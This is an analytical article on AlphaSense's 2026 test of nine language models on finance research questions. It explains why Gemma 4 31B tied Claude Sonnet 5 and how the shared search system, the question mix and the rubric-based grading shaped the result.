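# AlphaSense's finding that Gemma 4 31B matches Claude Sonnet 5 on finance questions

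## What AlphaSense published and which models it compared

On 5 August 2026 AlphaSense, a company that sells business research and the software for searching it, published a test of nine AI language models on 245 finance research questions. Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, and Gemma 4 31B, which Google lets anyone download for free, both scored 1.34 for the quality of their answers. Gemma cost roughly one-fortieth as much per question as Claude.

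*Frontier AI Models Need Frontier Context* (Ackerson and Campos, 2026) mainly argues that in finance and business research, the quality of an answer now depends less on the model's intelligence than on the documents it is given. The Gemma result is the last of four short remarks about particular models near the top of the article, and it gets one paragraph further down. Chris Ackerson and Daniel Campos both work for AlphaSense and are among the people who work on the search system they report on. Ackerson leads the company's product work on search and AI and came from IBM Watson. Campos is an engineer with a doctorate in computer science who previously held research posts at Microsoft, Neeva and Snowflake.

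AlphaSense's table covers nine models. Five are proprietary and four are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters.

| Model | Weights | Relative answer quality | Authors' comment, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proprietary | 1.73 | Best quality, at a good price for it |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 1.60 | Solid baseline |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proprietary | 1.46 | Fetches too much; dearest per question |
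| Kimi K3 | Open | 1.44 | Cheap tokens, but uses many |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Proprietary | 1.34 | Solid, but expensive beside the alternatives |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 1.34 | Sonnet 5's quality at about one-fortieth of the cost |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 1.31 | Competitive open-weight option |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Proprietary | 1.30 | Fast and light |
| Inkling | Open | 1.29 | Promising base for further training |

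The score is each model's result divided by that of the vector search baseline, a simpler system that finds passages only by similarity of meaning. The baseline counts as 1.0, so 1.34 means a result about a third better. Each score is a median from runs in July 2026, in which other language models marked the answers against requirements fixed in advance.

Gemma tied with Sonnet 5, which ranked in the middle of the models tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.39 higher than both, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.26 higher. The five lowest-scoring models, which include Anthropic's small, fast Haiku 4.5, were within 0.05 of one another. Several cheaper models, including Gemma, therefore scored close to Sonnet 5.

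### AlphaSense and its interest in the result

AlphaSense sells access to a library of more than 500 million business documents, along with search and AI tools. The library holds company filings, earnings call transcripts, brokers' research, news, and interviews with industry experts. Its customers include investment banks, hedge funds, asset managers, consultancies and the strategy departments of large corporations. The company's finance chief told AlleyWatch, a technology news site, in June 2026 that customers pay through subscriptions and bundles of credits.

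That same month AlphaSense (2026) announced $350 million in new funding at a valuation of $7.5 billion, and listed Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Pfizer among its customers. Its previous valuation, in 2024, was $4 billion, according to eWeek's *AlphaSense Hits $7.5B Valuation After $350M Funding Round*. By late August AlphaSense (2026) was reporting 7,800 customers and more than $700 million in annual recurring revenue.

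AlphaSense also buys a lot of AI model usage. Agents, meaning software in which a model carries out a task over many steps by itself, now perform over 90% of the research projects on its platform, which uses 500 billion tokens a week. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, and model makers charge by the token. If AlphaSense sent all 500 billion to Sonnet 5 at the list price for text the model reads, the bill would be about $1 million a week. The real mix of models and prices is surely different, but at that volume AlphaSense has good reason to test cheaper models.

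It has a commercial reason to like the answer, too. The article opens with a question that the authors say people keep asking them: why does AlphaSense still invest so heavily in search, when a strong model "can just read everything"? If that were right, a bank could connect the best available model to a feed of documents and do without AlphaSense's search system. A table in which a free model draws level with a commercial one, both of them using that system, is evidence for the opposite view. AlphaSense promotes the article alongside SuperAnalyst, its own research agent, and in the August announcement Ackerson described the platform as "frontier-model agnostic and token efficient". (A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time.)

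AlphaSense's interest in the results doesn't make the numbers wrong. The company has more to gain from all nine scores being well above the baseline than from one outside supplier beating another, although a narrow spread between models does help its argument. Its one financial link to Google is through CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company Alphabet, which invested in AlphaSense in 2023, as Teena Jose reported in Entrepreneur India, and was still an investor in June 2026. That seems a weak reason for suspicion, since an OpenAI model is first in the table and Gemini, Google's commercial line, isn't included.

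### The two models

Google released Gemma 4 31B in April 2026 as the largest of a family of small models. The "31B" refers to its number of parameters, which Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gives as 30.7 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. At two bytes each, they take up about 61 gigabytes, which is why Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, could say that the model fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification.

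Gemma's weights are free, so users can choose where to run the model, though someone still has to own or rent the chips. AlphaSense uses hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras, and Ackerson and Campos say Gemma runs 10 to 20 times faster on it.

Gemma can take in up to 256,000 tokens at once, about the length of two novels. It can call outside tools using a fixed format, which it needs to run searches. At launch, Google said it ranked third among open models on a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers.

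Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026. Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, between the small Haiku and the large Opus. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Sonnet 5*, presents it as a model for agent work that can make plans, operate browsers and command lines, and work for long stretches without supervision. Anthropic does not release the model's weights, and it charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These prices were introductory at first, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Cuts AI Agent Costs With Claude Sonnet 5 Rollout* (2026) reported that they would rise to $3 and $15 after August. Anthropic instead made the lower prices permanent on 10 August, five days after AlphaSense published its article.

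Sonnet 5 was never Anthropic's best model. The launch post describes its performance as close to that of Opus 4.8, and Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) noted that the company had still stronger models, Mythos and Fable, under restricted access. On AlphaSense's questions, Sonnet 5 was not especially close to Opus 4.8, scoring 1.34 against 1.60. The tie is therefore partly due to a middling result for Sonnet 5, as well as a good one for Gemma.

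Few people would have predicted AlphaSense's finding from general tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* compares Gemma with Sonnet 5's predecessor on an index that combines ten evaluations. Sonnet 4.6 scored 30 at its highest effort setting, and Gemma scored 15 with its reasoning mode on. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as a substantial improvement on Sonnet 4.6.

Ackerson and Campos do not say which settings they used for either model in their account of the method. Sonnet 5 users can choose how much effort the model spends on a task, which changes the quality and cost of its work, and Gemma users can switch step-by-step reasoning on or off. Google and Anthropic have both released newer models since the test, so the table describes the choice a buyer faced in July 2026.

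### One question, from typing to answer

The article includes 14 synthetic sample questions written to resemble what customers ask. In the first, an analyst wants the latest commentary on same-store sales at seven restaurant chains. Same-store sales are sales at outlets that were already open a year earlier, and investors watch them because they exclude growth from opening new branches. The question identifies the chains only by their stock tickers, such as MCD for McDonald's and DPZ for Domino's. The analyst wants two lines per chain, one on the second quarter of 2026 and one on the full year.

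Software first splits the typed question into perhaps a hundred tokens. At Sonnet 5's prices, processing them costs about 0.02 cents, and later steps account for nearly all of the total cost.

The model cannot answer from what it learned in training. Gemma's training data, for instance, stop at January 2025, well over a year before that quarter. The model needs retrieval, which means finding relevant documents or passages and giving them to the model before it answers. Retrieval helps Gemma outside finance as well. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma scored 19.5% without search and 26.5% with it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.

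The harness, the software around the model, manages this by giving the model a list of its search tools, running the queries it writes and returning the results. Writing a good query is hard partly because companies' financial years differ. Starbucks, one of the seven, starts its financial year in the autumn, so its second quarter of 2026 ended in March, while McDonald's second quarter ended in June. Ackerson and Campos list this sort of calendar arithmetic among the reasons why strong models search badly, along with abbreviations that could refer to more than one company.

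A successful query for Domino's might return a passage from the company's earnings call of 8 July 2026, in which management reported US same-store sales growth of 3.1% for the second quarter. Ackerson and Campos use that passage as their example of good evidence because it gives a specific figure and comes from the company itself. A broker's note from two days later, which mentions improving sales but gives no number, earns only partial credit.

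The model reads the search results and decides whether to search again. It still has six chains to cover, and it may have to recognise that a document it needs does not exist yet, because companies report on different days. Each round gives the model more passages to read, and the extra tokens add to the bill. A model that keeps searching can run up a large cost and then write a worse answer because many of its passages are near-duplicates, which is how AlphaSense explains Opus 5's poor results. When the model stops searching, it writes the 14 lines.

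All nine models in the table searched the same collection of documents using AlphaSense Search, the company's own search system. Each model still had to decide what to search for and write an answer from the results, so a weakness in either task could lower its score.

### How the claim travelled

Ackerson and Campos state the Gemma result in two ways. In the summary near the top of the article, they write that Gemma delivers "the same performance at 40x lower cost than Sonnet 5". In the commentary under the table, they more carefully write that Gemma matches Sonnet 5 "on answer quality" at "roughly" 40 times lower cost.

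The second version fits the evidence better. AlphaSense scored the retrieved documents separately from the written answers, and the nine-model table includes only the answer scores. "Performance" would also normally include speed, which AlphaSense counts as an advantage for Gemma. Its advice on using the model is also modest. AlphaSense calls Gemma's quality good enough for many tasks and recommends it as a helper to which a stronger model can hand parts of a job, but it still sends planning and deep multi-step reasoning to frontier models.

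On 21 August Google's Gemma account repeated the claim. Two days later Gigazine, a Japanese technology news site, ran a headline that limited the claim to some tasks. That limit is fair because every question came from finance and business research, and both models answered using one company's search system.

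## Which finance tasks were tested

Each finance task in AlphaSense's test is a research question that a model answers in writing, using documents it finds through search. The answer must usually be current as of a given date, and the person asking often accepts only certain kinds of source. One instruction that Ackerson and Campos quote limits the model to expert interviews, companies' own figures and reports from leading brokers.

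"Finance" describes the people who ask these questions better than it describes the subjects, which can be far from finance. One of the 14 sample questions is about schools that train air-conditioning technicians, and another is about the US tariff on wind turbine parts from Vietnam. On 20 August, two AlphaSense engineers published *The Library You Can't Crawl* (Campos and Schwartz, 2026), a follow-up study that uses the same questions. It gives another example, a question about why ships that carry vehicles are using the Panama Canal more often. An investor in shipping might need the answer, but so might a port manager.

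The documents are more typical of finance. Campos and Schwartz found that 41% of the evidence for these questions came from brokers' research and interviews with experts, which are not on the open web. Regulatory filings made up 22% and company press releases 15%, and the rest came from earnings calls, news and investor presentations. AlphaSense sells access to all of these, so the percentages probably partly reflect what is in its library.

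### The mix of questions

AlphaSense sorted the questions in four ways, including by use case. The largest use-case groups are company research (53 questions) and financial data and modelling (42), followed by earnings and events (24) and a general group (24). Seven smaller groups, with 13 to 17 questions each, cover deals, industries, competitors, expert interviews, finding companies that meet some condition, regulation, and monitoring companies an analyst already follows.

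These use-case counts add up to 243, but the stated total is 245, and the other three classifications each add up to 245. The follow-up article refers to "the same 241 queries". Neither article explains the differences. The differences involve at most four questions, less than 2% of the set, so the general mix is probably as described.

The second classification is by capability, meaning the main thing the model has to do.

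| Capability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Retrieve information or look up a fact | 64 |
| Transform documents | 38 |
| Bring together qualitative material | 34 |
| Explain causes | 28 |
| Find everything on a theme | 28 |
| Work through a chain of linked steps | 18 |
| Find everything across a set of companies or other entities | 8 |
| Monitor a subject continuously | 8 |
| Forecast or extrapolate | 7 |
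| Numerical reasoning, comparison and other | 7 |
| Find everything across a period | 5 |

Ackerson and Campos do not define these labels. "Document transformation" presumably means putting the contents of documents into another form. One of the samples, for example, is a table of price increases taken from several years of earnings calls.

The questions ask for a number in 87 cases, a list in 34, a causal explanation in 32, a forecast in 21, the date of an event in 14 and a definition in 10. The other 47 are mostly qualitative. The questions are also grouped by depth of reasoning. The largest group is 163 open syntheses, in which the model combines material from many documents and the answer could take several acceptable forms. Another 62 are multi-step questions, where one finding determines what to look for next. The rest are 11 pinpoint look-ups and 9 "agentic actions", a label that suggests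 carrying out a task as well as answering.

More than a third of the answers are numbers, but at most seven questions mainly require numerical reasoning. Most of the numerical answers must therefore be published figures that the model has to find. Each question has only one capability label, so some of the others may also involve arithmetic, but calculation is clearly not the main skill tested.

Forecasts seem to follow a similar pattern, with 21 answers in the form of a forecast but only seven questions labelled as forecasting. One sample suggests why. An analyst preparing for results from the jeweller Pandora wants each broker's recent growth estimate, rating and price target, so the model only has to collect forecasts the brokers have already made.

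The look-ups are harder than their name implies. The whole set has only 11 pinpoint questions, so at least 53 of the 64 look-ups must involve more than finding a single fact.

AlphaSense also deliberately made the wording difficult, with typos, mixed languages and contradictory instructions. Campos and Schwartz describe a request for news on Boeing and Airbus that excludes reports from before 15 May 2026 but also asks about the first quarter. Both companies had held their first-quarter earnings calls before that date. AlphaSense's system kept three documents from before the cut-off, which is probably what the analyst wanted, though it breaks the instruction as written.

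### Three sample questions

AlphaSense has not published the 245 questions. The synthetic samples give a fair idea of the kind of work involved, but outsiders can't use them to check the counts above or repeat the test. They also can't tell whether the samples are easier or harder than the real questions. Three of the samples, worked through below, cover most of the range.

In one sample task, an analyst wants the operating lease commitments of the food company Kraft Heinz (KHC) as of the first quarter of 2026. Operating leases are rental contracts, in this case mainly for warehouses, factories, offices and equipment. This looks like one of the easiest samples because it concerns one company and one figure.

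Kraft Heinz's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report it filed with the US securities regulator for the quarter that ended on 28 March, is the obvious place to search, but it contains no total for operating leases. Kraft Heinz states only that its contractual obligations had not changed materially since its last annual report, so the model has to detect that the figure is missing and search again.

The *Leases* note in the annual report, which covers the year to 27 December 2025, contains more than one candidate figure. Kraft Heinz was due to pay $629 million under its operating leases in future years. The same leases appear on its balance sheet as a smaller liability of $553 million, because money due later is worth less today. The company had also signed leases worth about $210 million that had not yet begun, some of which may turn out not to be operating leases.

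An analyst who asks for "commitments" most likely wants the $629 million. A good answer would give that figure with its December date, add that the company reported no material change by March, and perhaps mention the leases still to begin. A model could wrongly answer $625 million, a figure that appears in the quarterly report in a paragraph about a lease on a new distribution centre. That is the estimated cost of constructing the building, but it is close enough to the right figure to look convincing.

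The task takes two documents and some knowledge of accounting terms. It takes no calculation.

The request for a table of same-store sales at seven restaurant chains needs much more searching, because the model has to find separate documents for each chain. It also has to keep the figures comparable, since a chain may report one growth rate for the United States and another for the rest of the world.

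Dates cause the most trouble in this sample, because AlphaSense's marking scheme calls for company documents dated between 1 May and 13 July 2026, before either chain had published its second-quarter results. Domino's published on 20 July (Domino's, 2026) and McDonald's on 4 August (Chapman, 2026, *McDonald's U.S. sales growth stalls to 0.8% as gas prices bite*). A model working within those dates could have found management's remarks on how the quarter was going, but no final figure for either chain. It should tell the analyst so, and avoid the easy mistake of filling the line with the previous quarter's number.

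Ackerson and Campos' example of good evidence is a Domino's earnings call of 8 July reporting 3.1% growth. Domino's actually reported 0.1%, so the example appears to be invented, though it still illustrates the marking.

Starbucks' financial year differs from the calendar year, so the model must also decide whether the analyst means the company's second quarter or the calendar one, and ideally say which it chose. The task otherwise requires little reasoning. A patient junior analyst with a list of reporting dates could do it in an afternoon.

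The third sample is closer to a consulting assignment. The client wants an assessment of the Indian market for smart electricity meters, and for the radio modules that send their readings, from the point of view of one manufacturer, HPL Electric & Power. The client asks for an estimate of the market's potential size, its price history, customers' costs of switching supplier, the balance of supply and demand, and the economics of making each unit. The request also lists several business economics frameworks, including game theory, for predicting how competition will develop.

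No single document is likely to cover all this, so the model has to break the request into parts and search for each in company filings, brokers' reports and interviews with people in the industry. AlphaSense's marking scheme has 29 requirements for this sample, compared with 11 for the restaurant sample.

The reading is also harder, because sources may define the market differently or quote prices for different kinds of meter. Estimating the market's size by comparison with other countries requires assumptions about how similar those countries are. This sample therefore calls for analysis, some of which an economist might dispute. The result is still a written report based on documents, and its estimate of market size doesn't have to come from a working model whose assumptions the client can change.

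The set includes 163 open syntheses, so the smart-meter study may be more typical of it than the Kraft Heinz question. But few of the real questions are likely to require that much at once.

### Where document research ends and modelling begins

A discounted cash flow model is a good test of the boundary. Analysts use one to value a company by forecasting the cash it will generate each year and converting each amount into its value today. An amount C that arrives in t years is worth C / (1 + r)^t today, where r is the discount rate, roughly the yearly return an investor would demand. The company's value is the sum of these discounted amounts. Kraft Heinz's accountants did a smaller calculation of this kind when they discounted $629 million of lease payments to a liability of $553 million, at an average rate of 3.9%.

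Much of what goes into a valuation model can be looked up, including past sales, debts, leases and brokers' forecasts, and AlphaSense's questions test that part. The analyst must then choose assumptions, which can greatly affect the result. A business that generates $100 million a year for ever is worth $1.25 billion at a discount rate of 8% and about $1.43 billion at 7%. Documents can help an analyst argue for one rate or the other, but an AI model that finds every document correctly may still build a poor valuation. The 42 questions under "financial data and modelling" may include some modelling, but the small number labelled as numerical reasoning or forecasting suggests there isn't much.

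The test covers tables that a model can write as text, but not workbooks with formulas that recalculate when someone changes an input. In one sample, the analyst wants a table of companies developing certain weight-loss and diabetes drugs, with each company's market value, its 2025 revenue and the revenue brokers expect for 2028. A workbook can fail in ways a written table can't, such as when a formula refers to the wrong cell.

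The test did not cover slide decks, and AlphaSense's experience suggests that the rankings would not carry over to them. Claude Opus 5 scored below the older Opus 4.8 on the research questions, yet Ackerson and Campos call it a great model for generating slides. That is an impression from use, without scores, but it is a reason not to assume that Gemma and Sonnet 5 would also tie on slides.

None of the published samples requires a model to choose whether to buy or sell, or how much money to risk. An answer to the Pandora question would help an investor decide whether to hold the shares before the results, since the question covers the main arguments among investors and the brokers' price targets. But later share prices don't affect the scores, so a good research answer can score well even if a bad trade follows it.

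AlphaSense makes a similar distinction in its own products. It uses frontier models for coding, data analysis and producing Excel and PowerPoint files, as well as for the planning and deep multi-step reasoning mentioned earlier. Ackerson and Campos describe collecting the right documents as one step in a longer process, and currently the most expensive one. AlphaSense's *SuperAnalyst* page advertises an agent that goes on to build financial forecasts from the factors behind them and compare the results with brokers' expectations. The company's help page *Your always-on AI research analyst* also distinguishes running searches from producing the finished work afterwards.

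AlphaSense's policy on multi-step reasoning is harder to reconcile with the test results, because 62 of the questions are multi-step and Gemma equalled Sonnet 5 over the whole set. Gemma may have done worse on those questions and better on the others. Ackerson and Campos report that different models do best on different types of question, but they do not publish scores by type. Another possible explanation is that the multi-step work in AlphaSense's products is longer and harder than anything in the test.

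Other testers use "finance" in much the same way. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, a set of 927 questions, represents the work of an entry-level financial analyst with difficult questions about public companies' filings. Answering such questions is a time-consuming part of the job. According to a Contrary Research profile, AlphaSense's founders had themselves struggled to find business information with ordinary search tools.

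In the headline claim, "finance" means the research an analyst does before building a valuation or making a recommendation: finding what companies, brokers and experts have said, checking that it is current, and writing it up. Some of this work involves demanding written analysis. It excludes most modelling, making spreadsheets and slides, and investment decisions.

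## The search system that all the models shared

Every score in AlphaSense's table is for a model working with AlphaSense Search, so Gemma's 1.34 and Sonnet 5's score each reflect both the model and the search system. The baseline score of 1.0 is for a model using plain vector search over the same documents. That model is most likely Opus 4.8, which Ackerson and Campos call their baseline model.

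If so, the table shows roughly how much the search system matters. Opus 4.8 rose from 1.0 to 1.60 when AlphaSense replaced vector search with AlphaSense Search, while the best and worst of the nine models, all using AlphaSense Search, were only 0.44 apart. Gemma with AlphaSense Search also beat Opus 4.8 with vector search, although Opus 4.8 was well ahead when both used AlphaSense Search.

Ackerson and Campos give no vector search scores for Gemma or Sonnet 5, so we can't tell from their article whether the two would also tie on a plainer search system. Other studies give some idea of how much a shared system matters.

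### How plain vector search works

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns it into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. When a query arrives, the software turns it into a vector too, compares it with the stored ones and returns the passages whose vectors are closest.

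The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces back to a 1975 method based on the words that texts have in common. For a query q and a document d, the formula is

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. A result of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

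An invented example with two numbers per vector shows the weakness. Suppose a question about Domino's latest sales becomes (3, 4). A passage from last month's earnings call becomes (4, 3), and a similar passage from three years ago becomes (5, 5). The recent one scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the old one scores about 0.99. The software ranks the old passage first, even though that passage is useless to the analyst.

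The formula doesn't include a document's date or publisher. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) points out that the standard method assumes relevance depends only on similarity of meaning and never changes. *TEMPS* (2026) describes a typical result, in which the search returns a passage on the right subject that covers the wrong period. A search by topic alone can't distinguish that passage from the correct one.

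One remedy is to multiply the similarity by a freshness factor. If the factor halves every year, the three-year-old passage falls from 0.99 to 0.12, while last month's falls only from 0.96 to 0.91. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) used a reliability weight for each type of source in the same way. In their test on 120 health documents, the share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. The method takes very little work, though the test was small and its sources were clearly labelled.

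AlphaSense Search returns scores for freshness, authority and relevance along with its results, but the company hasn't published how it combines these scores. AlphaSense says it trained and tuned the system on tens of millions of searches.

Plain vector search is a fairly weak baseline. Ackerson and Campos defend it as a good stand-in for the typical data feed that vendors connect to AI models, which may be true. But a bank building its own system could also add weights for date and source, and its results would probably fall between the baseline's and AlphaSense's.

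### Three ways in which models search badly

AlphaSense says that strong models have three weaknesses when they search for themselves, and other researchers have found versions of all three.

The first is writing queries. Besides the calendar and ticker problems described earlier, a question may require what one speaker said on an earnings call. "JP Morgan" may mean the bank as a subject or its analysts as a source.

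In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked models for 500 individual figures from the database of their employer, the financial data company Daloopa. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.5, got 90.8% right, and 29 of its 46 errors came from confusion over time periods. In one case, a model requested 2023 to get revenue for the year that ended in March 2023, but Daloopa labels that year 2022. The model had interpreted the question correctly but used the wrong label. A vendor can fix that kind of error by documenting its system better, so not every search error reflects a weakness in the model.

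The second weakness is ranking sources. A company filing, an earnings call transcript, a broker's preview and a news article about the same results can have similar cosine scores, though an analyst would trust them to very different degrees. Ackerson and Campos accept that models understand what these documents are, but say it is difficult to find the right ones efficiently and put them in order.

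Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *FinAgentBench*, found something similar in older models. They gave o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 investors' questions and had them rank five types of company document by likely usefulness, then rank the passages inside a document. A model scored 1 when the first relevant item was at the top of its list, a half when it was second, a third when it was third, and so on. The models were much better at picking the right type of document, where they averaged 0.88 to 0.89, than at finding the right passages, where they averaged 0.54 to 0.57. Some drop was inevitable, because choosing among five types is easier than choosing among all the passages in a long filing.

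The third weakness is misjudging when to stop. A model may stop too early, for instance by accepting results for the last quarter of 2025 when the analyst wants current performance. Or it may search for too long, as AlphaSense says Opus 5 does, sometimes for something that doesn't exist, such as the results of a future quarter. The company says that the scores its search system returns help a model recognise when to stop, and that this is why a question costs about a third as much as with plain vector search.

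*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would stop searching when a search tool returned irrelevant paragraphs. When asked, the models called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time, yet most kept searching. Even after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models each answered at most 7% of questions. Adding a stopping rule to the instructions helped only partly. When the harness forced an answer after the fifth useless result, every model's performance with the broken tool improved.

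Sonnet 5 was the only model in that study that partly stopped on its own. Zhang and colleagues did not test Gemma. If Gemma is more like the other models, a harness that helps with stopping would help Gemma more than it helps Sonnet 5, and part of the tie would be due to the harness. That is only a guess, and the experiment used collections of just ten paragraphs per question.

### What each change to the system added

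AlphaSense also compared whole systems by counting how often the judges preferred one system's answers to the baseline's. It changed the system in stages and published a ratio for each stage. The last column below converts each ratio into the share of comparisons won, excluding any ties.

| System compared with the baseline | What AlphaSense changed | Preference | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 with AlphaSense Search | The search system | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
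| GPT-5.6 Sol with AlphaSense Search | The model | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in AlphaSense's tuned harness | Query writing, planning and the use of search scores | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| Several models with routing | Each task goes to the best model for its type | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |

Better search made the biggest difference, raising the share from 50% to 63%. Switching from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol then added only about one percentage point. The choice of model could still matter a lot, because these are the two strongest models in the table and switching to a weak one might lower the share by much more. Each step might also have looked larger or smaller if AlphaSense had tuned the harness before changing the model.

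Routing added about six points, more than the new model and the tuned harness together. That fits Ackerson and Campos' report that no single model won a majority of the questions. They don't say whether they used a separate set of questions to work out which model was best for each type of task. If they used the same 245 questions, the 2.8 probably makes routing look somewhat better than it is.

Preference ratios like these measure how often one answer beats another, while quality scores also reflect by how much. A system that was slightly better on every question would win every comparison but have a quality score barely above 1. So Gemma's 1.34 doesn't mean that judges preferred its answers 1.34 to 1. AlphaSense has published no preference ratios for Gemma or Sonnet 5.

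Ackerson and Campos themselves blur the two measures. They write that their search system makes any model "2x better", though no model in the table reaches 2.0, and they give 2.8 as the quality target for a search model they are training. The 2x and the 2.8 both seem to come from the preference ratios. Ackerson and Campos also claim a preference of more than 2 to 1 when only the search setup differs. In the staged comparison, changing only the search system gives 1.7 to 1, and the ratio passes 2 only after AlphaSense also changes the model and tunes the harness.

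### The follow-up on web search and licensed documents

On 20 August, Campos and Schwartz published a cleaner test of the search system. They kept the research software and the model the same and changed only the search system. One version used plain vector search over AlphaSense's documents, and another used the full AlphaSense Search over the same documents. The rest searched the open web through one of two commercial providers.

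The full system produced 82% more citable answers than vector search over the same files. Campos and Schwartz call an answer citable if a firm would let an analyst cite its source. The full system also returned much newer material. About 65% of it was less than 90 days old, compared with 12% for vector search. Roughly half of what vector search returned was at least 18 months old, which is the problem in the Domino's example on a large scale.

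Web search did even worse. About 80% of its results came from the least authoritative class of source, and about 40% of the evidence had no date. The model rarely tried to open pages, opening fewer than 5% of them and otherwise relying on extracts of a few hundred words. Nearly half of the pages it tried to open were unavailable. Campos and Schwartz estimate that web search costs 2.2 times as much and is 3.6 times less citable.

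The breakdown by requirement is less one-sided. The web and AlphaSense's library both had the evidence for 50% of the things that the questions explicitly asked for, and only the web had it for another 26%. The web therefore covered at least 76% of these requirements, and AlphaSense's library at most 74%. The web-only evidence included local news, trade blogs and information about private companies that don't file accounts.

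AlphaSense's advantage is in the quality of the sources. Its library alone met 60% of the requirements for authoritative sources, compared with 13% for the web alone. For evidence from the right period, the figures were 40% and 18%. These are sensible things to measure because analysts need recent, reliable sources, but they are also what AlphaSense sells, and its own staff decided how much they should count. The comparison with vector search is more convincing than the one with the web because both systems had the same documents.

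### Whether shared search makes models look alike

A model can answer a research question poorly because it never found the evidence or because it misread what it found. A good search system reduces the first problem for every model. If weaker models are also worse at searching, the system helps them most and narrows the gap in scores. By this argument, Gemma matched Sonnet 5 partly because both used AlphaSense's search system.

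*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this. The researchers tested models on 830 very hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. When each model had to search with the same tool, the proprietary GPT-4.1 answered 35% correctly and the open-weight Qwen3-32B answered 10%. When the researchers gave the models all the relevant documents, the scores were 93% and 83%, which narrowed the gap from 25 points to 10.

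Kim and Huang's finance test also supports this, though less clearly. The best systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored within 1.6 points of one another with access to Daloopa's database, but differed by as much as 51 points with web search alone and their reasoning modes on. Each system used its own company's search tool, and Anthropic's returned only short extracts, so differences between the tools accounted for much of the gap.

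The Financial Touchstone study removed differences in searching by giving every model the same passages. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked twenty models 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports. The six kinds of question included total revenue, cash flows and business segments. Software split each report into overlapping passages of 1,000 tokens and used plain vector search to pick the five closest to each question.

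For 575 of the questions, the retrieved passages did not contain enough information. The models averaged 12.0% on these questions and 77.9% on the rest, and retrieval accounted for 48.9% of all failures. This supports AlphaSense's main argument that finding the right documents is a large part of the problem. It also shows that a shared search system can make models look alike, because when it misses information, every model lacks it.

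On questions where retrieval succeeded, accuracy still ranged from 69.2% for GPT-4o to 88.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, a 19-point gap that comes from how well the models read the passages and answered. A Claude model marked most of the answers and two Claude models scored highest, which might suggest bias, but other judges agreed with the marks on 89% to 94% of a sample of 100.

In the Touchstone results, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 came third with 83.5%, ahead of the proprietary models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The study did not test Gemma 4 or Sonnet 5, but it suggests that shared evidence alone is unlikely to produce a tie between any two models.

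AlphaSense's models shared a search system but wrote their own queries, so their results could differ more than those of Spörer's models. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found large differences between six open-weight models that used the same search tool to answer the questions from *BrowseComp-Plus*. The models found between 52% and 79% of the key documents, and their accuracy ranged from 38% to 74%. On questions where only some of the models found a key document, those that found one were right 74% of the time, and the others were right 2% of the time.

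Gemma could therefore have fallen behind Sonnet 5 in searching, in reading, or in both. On average it either kept up in both or made up for weakness in one with strength in the other, which makes the tie more impressive than if AlphaSense had given both models the same passages. But AlphaSense Search probably does more to find the right passages than the simple tool Liu and colleagues used, since it also ranks by date and source.

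Changing the search system can reverse the order of two models. With a keyword search tool, Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 19% of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 14%. With a vector search tool over the same documents, Sonnet 4 scored 37% and Gemini 29%. A firm with its own search system would have to test Gemma and Sonnet 5 on it to see whether they still tie.

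## How the answers were marked

AlphaSense's questions rarely have one correct answer that software could check, so the company used rubrics, which are lists of weighted requirements. According to Ackerson and Campos, a generator (presumably a language model) writes a rubric for each question, and AlphaSense fixes it before running any system. Language models then judge how far each answer meets each requirement.

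The generator writes the requirements using only the question, its date and two labels derived from them, which show how much the answer depends on recent information and how broad a search it needs. Because it isn't given any answers, it can't tailor the requirements to one model's style. It also can't check whether the evidence it asks for exists, since it isn't given any documents.

A simple look-up question has three to five requirements, a comparison has 10 to 16, and a broad multi-step question has 18 to 30. Each requirement is worth a whole number of points from −5 to +5, but never zero. Requirements with negative points penalise typical failures, such as ignoring part of the question. For example, a question about hotels' revenue per room has 62 points available, with 26 for six mandatory checks and 36 for 14 signs of quality. Three penalties can deduct up to seven points.

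Every requirement belongs to one of seven axes.

| Axis | What the judges look for |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Every company, period, measure and comparison named in the question |
| Implicit | What a good analyst would add, such as a standard caveat or a conflict between sources |
| Temporal | Documents that are current for their type, so that fresh news can't replace the latest filing |
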